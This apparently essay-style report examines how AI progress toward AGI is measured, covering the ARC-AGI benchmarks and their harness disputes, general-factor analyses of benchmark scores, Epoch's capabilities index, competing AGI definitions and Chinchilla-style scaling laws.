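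The complaint that critics change their standards after a machine meets them is partly fair. A critic who says that only a thinking machine could become chess champion, and then decides after the match that chess doesn't require thought, made a mistake and should admit it. But changing their mind can still be reasonable. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. We are used to making this inference about people, but it fails for a machine engineers built to play chess.

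Early successes are also subject to a selection effect. Suppose people propose ten tests that all seem to require general intelligence, but two have shortcuts nobody has noticed. Engineers will probably pass those two first, because a shortcut takes less work. Those successes are then an unrepresentative sample of the ten tests, and a skeptic can reasonably discount both because neither required general intelligence.

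This reply gets weaker as successes accumulate, since machines would eventually pass the eight tests without shortcuts too. It also becomes suspect if the skeptic only finds the shortcut after a machine passes. Skeptics can address this by saying in advance what result would count, or by building a test without shortcuts, as Chollet tried to do in 2019.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. For a single task, his measure is roughly

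(skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is an average over the whole range. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that fits the practice examples would fail in the situations that come later. Deep Blue does badly on this measure because its engineers gave it so much prior knowledge of chess, and the lookup table does badly because it needs so much experience.

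Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the one true definition of intelligence, only that researchers can use it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. If that is right, a test built on Chollet's definition measures part of general intelligence, and we don't know how much it leaves out.

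The test he published with the definition is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids, each grid at most 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might make the shapes fall as if under gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the matching second one.

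Several features of ARC-AGI are meant to prevent shortcuts. Each puzzle follows a different rule, so a solver can't simply reuse an earlier solution, and official scores come from puzzles that the organizers don't publish. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers, and the difference between inside and outside. Children typically have this knowledge by age four. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

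### o3 and the first version

For several years, large language models did badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering.

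Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He thought earlier models retrieved a memorized procedure that matched the question, while o3 could put together a new procedure for a new puzzle. He speculated that it did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as AlphaZero searches through possible moves.

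He still denied that o3 was AGI, writing that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI". The model failed some puzzles that people find very easy, and early trials suggested that it might score under 30% on the next version of the test, where a smart person would score over 95%. He also set a criterion in advance: AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This answers the charge of moving goalposts quite well, because new tests are part of the plan from the start.

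The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* objects that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it didn't start from scratch as people do. "Cheated" is too strong, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles so that test-takers can learn the format, and o3 still had to find rules it hadn't seen. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

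Other programs have reached similar scores by plainly narrow methods. By the time of o3's result, a large combination of programs from the ARC competition could score 81% on the private puzzles. In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* that a tiny model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, on which o3 had scored 82.8% in its cheaper setting. Cognizant trained the model only on ARC data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. ARC-AGI-1 therefore had shortcuts after all. o3's skill at mathematics and programming suggests that its own method was more general, but that evidence comes from outside the test.

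### The second version and the problem of lookalike puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the colored grids but required more steps of reasoning, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. At least two untrained people had solved each puzzle. In May 2025 o3 scored 3%. Chollet had correctly forecast a score under 30%, although the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by May was different from the one he had tested.

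A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treats the result as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's declaration that o3 was AGI. The argument works if an AGI must be able to do what ordinary people find manageable, but it applies only to o3. The best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%, and late that year Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, or 54% with a harness that made it check and refine its answers. In September 2026 OpenAI reported about 95% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch post, though that figure is not directly comparable with the competition scores, which were measured on fully private puzzles.

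By then ARC Prize had reason to think the test no longer measured what it once had. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a table of numbers. The prompt included neither the name of the test nor the meaning of the numbers, but the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code that ARC puzzles use. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

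The suspected shortcut is training on puzzles similar to the test's, which is subtler than memorizing answers. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Eventually the private puzzles are not very different from ones the model has practiced. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened by accident or on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores. In 2019 the shortcut barely existed, because no model could learn from reasoning of this kind. A test can therefore lose construct validity as technology changes, even if its questions stay the same.

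ARC-AGI-2 blocked some of the older shortcuts. Cognizant's small model scored only about 17% on it. Another very small network, which won a 2025 prize for solving 45% of the first version, solved 8% of the second. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program that has no neural network and is built around a search for short explanatory rules. The program solved about 13% of the public puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each.

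In the January 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues said that AGI had not arrived by Chollet's 2024 criterion. They argued that reasoning models succeed in subjects that their training covered well and where a computer can check the answers, whereas human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. They wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction.

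### The third version and its two harnesses

With ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that Astra played, ARC Prize tried to prevent training on lookalike games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 110 of the 135 games are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones. They also compared games with one another, and considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

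The percentages are not the share of games that a system wins. For each level that it completes, the system earns

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes ten times as many moves as the human baseline earns 1% for that level, and later levels count for more. The formula follows Chollet's definition in rewarding systems that learn a game from little experience.

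At the test's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Chollet said around that time that any rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He therefore accepted in advance that a jump in the score would be evidence of such progress. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. In September, Astra reached 62.7%.

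Before that last result, OpenAI had objected to the conditions of the test. ARC Prize's original policy was to give models no special software, on the grounds that an AGI should not need "task-specific external handholding". ARC Prize had evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University had written special software, called a harness, that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the same model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the skill shown in the first game had come from the people who wrote the harness.

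OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, as it does in its own products. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

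ARC Prize responded by testing Astra both ways, which produced the scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The press then often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had earned its score under the standard conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. Under the standard conditions, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

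The lower number is better for ranking models, because ARC Prize's standard conditions treat every company's model alike. The higher number is more suitable for comparing Astra with a person, because human players don't forget their reasoning after each move, and OpenAI's memory features contain no advice about the games, unlike the harnesses that ARC Prize originally warned against. The case of Claude Opus 5 is less clear. TNW reports that the model cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but how much this shows about Opus 5 depends on how much strategy Nvidia's engineers put into the harness.

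Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. This concern hardly applies to the choice of reasoning effort, which made little difference once Astra kept its reasoning. It applies more to the choice of harness, for which ARC Prize published both results.

Astra's notes give some indication of how it plays, which neither number shows directly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that earlier models sometimes beat a level without learning the game, and so could not build on their success. Astra instead invented a compact shorthand for each game. It recorded where the objects were and which control moved which part, then wrote out the next moves in order. This looks much more like a general method than Deep Blue's formula does.

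This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that had practiced on many similar games might write the same kind of notes. ARC Prize had warned in March about training on synthetic lookalikes of its games, and outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data to rule this out. The pass was probably more general than the competition programs' success on ARC-AGI-1, but in the terms of the invented example, it still falls somewhere between "general" and "unknown".

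ARC Prize called Astra's performance a "step-function change". Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

### How Chollet's expectations changed

Chollet has changed his mind about language models more than about what a test can prove. In 2019 he compared deep learning systems to an elaborate lookup table. In a 2024 interview, some months before o3, he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) recently quoted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He argued that language models had drawn attention and money away from other ideas. After o3 he wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI, but he also took the result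 as confirmation that making the old models bigger would not have been enough.

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation's team expected the number of moves to separate people from machines, with models needing many more than people even when they won. That difference lasted less than six months. ARC Prize now reports that Astra, when it kept its reasoning, used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

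Chollet's forecasts of the next test's difficulty have been more accurate. After models passed each test, he and his colleagues built another that people could solve and the leading models could not. It is now unclear whether they can do so again. ARC Prize says it is looking at how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, and Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Most people don't find innovation easy. If models fail a test that ordinary people would also fail, then by Chollet's own criterion this won't show that AGI is still missing.

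### What the ARC tests measure

The most basic criticism concerns construct validity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may tie the definition of AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The small specialized models show that ARC-AGI-1 did measure this narrower skill. ARC-AGI-3 covers a wider range of abilities, but its games still take place on a small grid.

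Critics also dispute the comparison with people. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person would score 100%. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* compares the scoring to "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result, and estimates that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the public games is 48%. The human baseline has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later changed it to roughly the median of those who finished a level.

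ARC Prize sensibly compared models with competent players, since it wanted to know whether a machine could match what people are capable of. But if OpenAI's estimate is about right, Astra's 62.7% was already better than an average person's score, especially as the private games are harder. The original comparison of 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI made the gap look wider than it would have with typical players.

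In 2019, Chollet proposed a stricter standard, that the makers of a test should be able to say what broad abilities a good result predicts and how well it predicts them, ideally with statistics. Testing the games on hundreds of people showed how hard they are for humans, but not what a good score predicts. ARC Prize's best evidence for that is its tests' record. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 set the new reasoning models apart when they appeared in late 2024, after years in which bigger models had barely improved on it, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose in 2025 as AI became really useful for programming. That record is better than chess's, but it consists of two episodes, both involving the same family of models, and ARC Prize interpreted them afterward.

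If ARC-AGI-3 measures general ability, the eightfold rise in score from Sol to Astra should come with clear gains on unrelated tests. The results TNW cites from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own evaluations, are mixed. Astra scored 61 on the company's broad index of intelligence, the same as Sol. It did better at long office-type projects and invented false answers less often, but did worse on a set of economically valuable tasks and on reasoning over long documents. Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests the next day, and Astra shared first place on a revised index a few days later, so the first comparison may have understated its gains.

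## Whether general intelligence is one thing that systems approach by degrees

GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC Prize's games came with mixed results on other tests, but comparing two models can't show much about how abilities are related. Researchers have now looked at many models at once. If AI abilities reliably rise together, an advance in one is evidence about the others, which could partly substitute for a linking theory. Researchers could infer from a better score in mathematics that better scores in law and medicine are more likely, without knowing what general intelligence consists of. Mitchell's objection that narrow and general intelligence don't lie on a continuum would also look weaker.

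### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The correlation between two sets of scores measures this tendency. It is 1 when they rise in perfect step, 0 when they have no such relation, and negative when one falls as the other rises. Among people, the correlations between cognitive tests are almost all positive. A single weighted average of the scores, called the general factor or *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation.

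Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small abilities, and that two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. On Thomson's view, *g* is a useful summary of the scores but doesn't cause them.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same analysis to language models, using published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than *g* does in people. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66%.

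The main problem with such figures is that scores on different tasks can correlate simply because they all rise over time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with skill at arithmetic because both increase with age. New models likewise beat old ones at almost everything because developers keep using more computation, more data and better methods. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about its own data: "models separated by years differ on almost any task".

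Krakauer therefore estimated how much scores on each benchmark rose over time and subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. These are the remaining correlations between three of his five benchmarks, rounded to one decimal place:

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
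| School arithmetic | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that was unusually good at one of these for its date was usually good at the others too. The size of the general factor follows from such a table. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, one factor accounts for

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. For five unrelated tests that is 20%, and for five perfectly correlated ones it is 100%. The average correlation among Krakauer's five benchmarks, after his correction for time, was 0.71. This gives 77%, which is the figure he reports.

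So the general factor is not just a result of steady improvement over time. But correcting for release date doesn't remove differences in computation. Companies often release a large and a small model in the same month, and the large one is usually better at every kind of task because its developer used more computation on it. The remaining 77% may therefore still reflect differences in resources more than any single underlying ability.

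A correlation between abilities can be used for prediction even if its common cause lies outside the models. For a child of unknown age, shoe size is evidence about arithmetic ability, because older children tend to have bigger feet and know more arithmetic. But giving a child bigger shoes won't improve their arithmetic, and training a model intensively on one benchmark may do little for its other abilities. A milestone is good evidence about other abilities if it came from something that usually improves all of them, and poor evidence if developers pursued it separately.

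### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer's title refers to a decline in how much of the variation among models the general factor accounts for. It accounted for 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Among four models released after that, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared, it accounted for 64% on a slightly smaller set of benchmarks. Krakauer thinks that developers at first all trained larger models on more text, and then began to specialize.

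If Krakauer is right, milestones have become less informative about general ability than they were in 2023. The evidence for this is thin. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test of the latest period. The earlier decline may be due to rising average scores, which went from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models are near the top of a test, the real differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the variation in their scores. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models, also warns that leaderboard scores contain a lot of measurement noise.

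Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. This inference is doubtful. Because the general factor is close to a plain average of the five scores, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

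The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. They include competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic and programming (0.53). If these groups are real, a record in competition mathematics is better evidence about scientific reasoning than about routine programming.

Researchers disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and others that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The number found depends partly on which tests and models researchers include, and developers and benchmark designers choose both.

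### Epoch's single scale

Epoch AI goes further and gives each model one number. The practical difficulty is that leading models soon score close to 100% on most benchmarks, so researchers rarely run old and new models on the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that

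score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above that point scores about 73%, and one half a unit below it scores about 27%.

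A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them through other models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

They found that the capability of leading models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pace seemed to almost double around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is tentative because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Epoch now publishes the scores, regularly updated, as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

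The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so it can't prove that general ability is a single thing. But the formula could have fit the scores badly if abilities were mostly unrelated, and it instead accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores. In a separate analysis, Epoch found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's result on one benchmark therefore predicts its results in other categories nearly as well as its results in the same category.

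The errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the image benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this pattern "Claudiness" after the models that show it most clearly. Developers can evidently improve some abilities more than others, though so far this has made less difference to scores than overall capability has.

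Chollet wanted test makers to show what a good score predicts, and Ho and colleagues did this to some extent for the index. They compared it with the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. But according to Epoch, correlations with time horizons look high partly because the models come from different years.

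Even a perfect index of this kind wouldn't measure the distance to AGI. The scale has no maximum, and nobody knows which score, if any, would correspond to AGI. Fermi, by contrast, knew when he measured k = 0.87 that he needed to exceed 1. A forecaster can extend Epoch's trend to predict future index scores, and from those roughly how well models will do on known benchmarks, but needs another reason to call any particular score AGI. Ho and colleagues also note that their benchmarks are probably weighted toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and are far from covering all economically useful tasks.

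### Abilities that all the models lack

Correlations also cannot reveal an ability that every test-taker lacks, which is a more serious limitation than any of these problems. If nobody in a class speaks Finnish, every student gets zero on a Finnish test. Because the scores don't vary, they don't correlate with anything, and a teacher who looks only at correlations will miss the gap. Similarly, a strong general factor shows that some models are better than others at most of the tested abilities, but not that the best models have all the abilities that people have.

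Researchers often call AI abilities "jagged", meaning that one system can be excellent at tasks people find hard and poor at tasks people find easy. This is compatible with a strong general factor. All the abilities that models already have could improve almost in lockstep from one generation to the next, and the models could still lack an ability that every healthy adult has.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set out to find such gaps. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrow a standard theory of human abilities, which psychologists built from more than a century of work on correlations between tests. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth ten points, and adapt tests that psychologists use with people. A system with all 100 points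 is an AGI. They gave GPT-4 a total of 27 and GPT-5 a total of 57:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
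| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The memory tasks include remembering the gist of a story after a delay and sticking to a correction given the week before. GPT-5 also got no points for visual reasoning, which includes recognizing a rotated shape and choosing the flat pattern that folds into a cube. These scores date from October 2025, and later models may well do better.

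Developers can hide a system's weakness by relying on one of its strengths, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier events. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they're right, success on short tests can make a system look more general than it is, since short tests rarely require lasting memory. Someone who cares only about results can reply that a successful workaround is an ability, and that developers can test whether it scales.

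### A destination or a path

The total rose from 27 in 2023 to 57 in 2025, and a straight line through those points would reach 100 around 2029. The 30-point gain came from abilities that were already responding to developers' methods, and memory storage contributed nothing. Treating the totals as a distance covered assumes that the missing abilities are about as easy to obtain as the ones gained so far, and nothing in the framework supports that assumption.

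Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. The equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and a system with 90 points and no memory storage would be severely impaired. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit it, however good the others are. On that analogy, progress should depend more on the lowest score than on the sum.

Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, scores ten faculties separately and does not add the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least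 a secondary education, then report the share of those adults the system outperformed.

The human comparison is the main improvement. A system might beat half of the sample on every faculty, or 99% of it, and the phrase "human-level" tends to blur this large difference. But so far this is only a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with imaginary systems and say that good tests are still lacking for much of what the plan covers, including learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. An unnoticed gap would matter most in those areas.

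The two frameworks also differ on whether a top score would establish AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI so that a full score is sufficient. For Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind people on any one of their ten faculties would fall short of human generality, but they would want further scrutiny before drawing a conclusion even about a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

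Neither framework describes a path to general intelligence, which would include the order in which abilities can come, the resources each one takes, and whether gaining one helps with the next. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out mechanisms because they want to judge what a system can do, however it works. Hendrycks and colleagues come a little closer to describing a path. They identify memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck and suggest addressing it with a component that continually adjusts the model's parameters in response to experience, which is a testable conjecture about the next step.

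Still, a list of the abilities AGI requires helps in judging milestones. If the list is right, a system that gains a missing ability has met a condition it previously failed. Deep Blue couldn't be judged this way in 1997, because nobody had agreed on such a list. Even with a correct list, nobody knows how much closer each gain brings AGI, because the last missing ability could take six months or sixty years to achieve.

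The lists are open to dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists chose the ten abilities before the argument about AI began, so a developer can't quietly drop the inconvenient ones. However, a system that covers all ten domains may still not cope with new conditions, and Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to do so. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings that researchers give to "generality", including the variety of tasks a system can do, the ability to learn any task with training, and success on data it hasn't seen. A system can advance in one of these senses without advancing in another. The paper concludes that the field should drop AGI as its guiding goal and pursue several specific goals.

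### AGI as a point where nothing special happens

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, reached a related conclusion in 2025. They argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no capability threshold marks a sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first test unmistakably succeeded and whose use changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be observable in this way or immediately important.

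Part of their argument is about economics. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganize. The rest is about different kinds of definitions of AGI. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, then it depends on laws and institutions as well as on the system. For example, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if nobody permits it to run experiments on patients. If AGI means having humanlike internal processes, nobody knows how to observe those processes. If it means good behavior on tests, developers can optimize for the tests.

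Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a stronger version of OpenAI's o3 that is superhuman at chess because it downloads a chess program. Such a system might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail at many real tasks. In their view, asking whether X leads to AGI may not be worthwhile, even if the answer is yes. It would be more useful to ask whether X leads to a particular effect, such as job losses in a given industry.

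Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a visible threshold is persuasive, but systems could still be approaching something without one. There is no moment at which a child becomes an adult, yet a fifteen-year-old is closer to adulthood than a five-year-old. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they could be wrong about AI systems that improve themselves, which might produce sudden changes. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, so a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being an AGI.

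### Claims that AGI has already arrived

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, writing with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in a 2026 commentary in *Nature* that current systems are already generally intelligent. They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. But they say we attribute general intelligence to other people based on their behavior, without looking inside their heads, and that language models have provided more than enough evidence by the same standard. They would also count a system that, like the Oracle of Delphi, answers questions well but never sets its own goals. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes from the commentary and collects philosophers' responses.

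The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behavior isn't our only evidence about other people. We also know that their answers come from a human brain. A large enough lookup table could give the same answers without being intelligent. Like Chollet's argument about chess, this shows that behavior doesn't prove intelligence. But it doesn't show that language models are like lookup tables, and they are far too small to contain a table of every possible conversation.

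Another commenter, Daniel Story, finds the four researchers inconsistent. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics mention tasks that involve a body, they call this a bias toward humans. The standard they apply does seem looser than the one they begin with, and it is certainly looser than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. The two groups' standards differ partly in whether they allow a generally intelligent system to have severe gaps. Someone who can't form new memories would also score badly on memory storage, but few people would say that person lacks general intelligence.

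If AGI already exists in this sense, forecasts that it is near are out of date. Whether a milestone led to AGI becomes a historical question about which earlier achievements contributed to today's language models. Forecasters would need another name for whatever they still expect to happen.

Greg Brockman made a similar claim about Astra, but without a definition we cannot tell which of Astra's results were supposed to establish the claim. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about the label. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and an arrangement that would require independent experts to verify a declaration of AGI. They think AGI is better understood as a contested area of research than as a milestone for a company to announce.

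### Calls for clearer milestones

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, denied in January 2026 that AGI had arrived. Some commentators had said that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra replied that the model still couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and that AI agents lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. But she doesn't think this dispute is very interesting, because the term "AGI" is so vague that people can easily water it down.

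Cotra proposes a different target, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine raw materials and build chip factories, and would eventually have to invent new technology as resources ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd, which suggests that the two sides agree less about the future than their shared use of "AGI" implies.

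Progress toward Cotra's target is easier to identify, because anyone can list the steps in keeping a chip factory running and check which still need people. A robot that repairs a power line without help would clearly be progress, whereas a high score on a set of puzzles would count as progress only with a further argument. The drawback is that her target requires much more than most definitions of AGI, including physical work and the actual deployment of robots, so a system could do every cognitive task as well as people and still fall short of it.

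Gary Marcus, who rejected the claims about Astra, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* and so put his name to a list of conditions that AI systems can gradually meet. The list also indicates how much a single success could count. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract reasoning that the ARC tests measure under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points. Even full marks there would have raised its total only from 57 to 60.

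## Scaling as a path

Many people who expect AGI soon think developers don't need to know in advance how they will obtain the abilities that models still lack. More computation and data have reliably made models better at predicting text, and better prediction has brought a wide range of abilities with it. They see no reason why the remaining abilities should be different. Their argument relies on this measured pattern continuing rather than on a theory of intelligence.

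The argument has three links:

- More computation and data reduce a model's error at predicting text.
- A lower error brings better performance on tasks.
- Better performance on enough tasks amounts to general ability.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish two questions that people often confuse. Continuation is whether scaling will keep producing gains at the largest budgets, and sufficiency is whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence. Someone can be confident about continuation and still doubt sufficiency.

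### From computation to loss

Researchers call this error the loss. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text. It can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their final losses:

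L(N, D) = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the added loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the added loss from its limited training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

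The group's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

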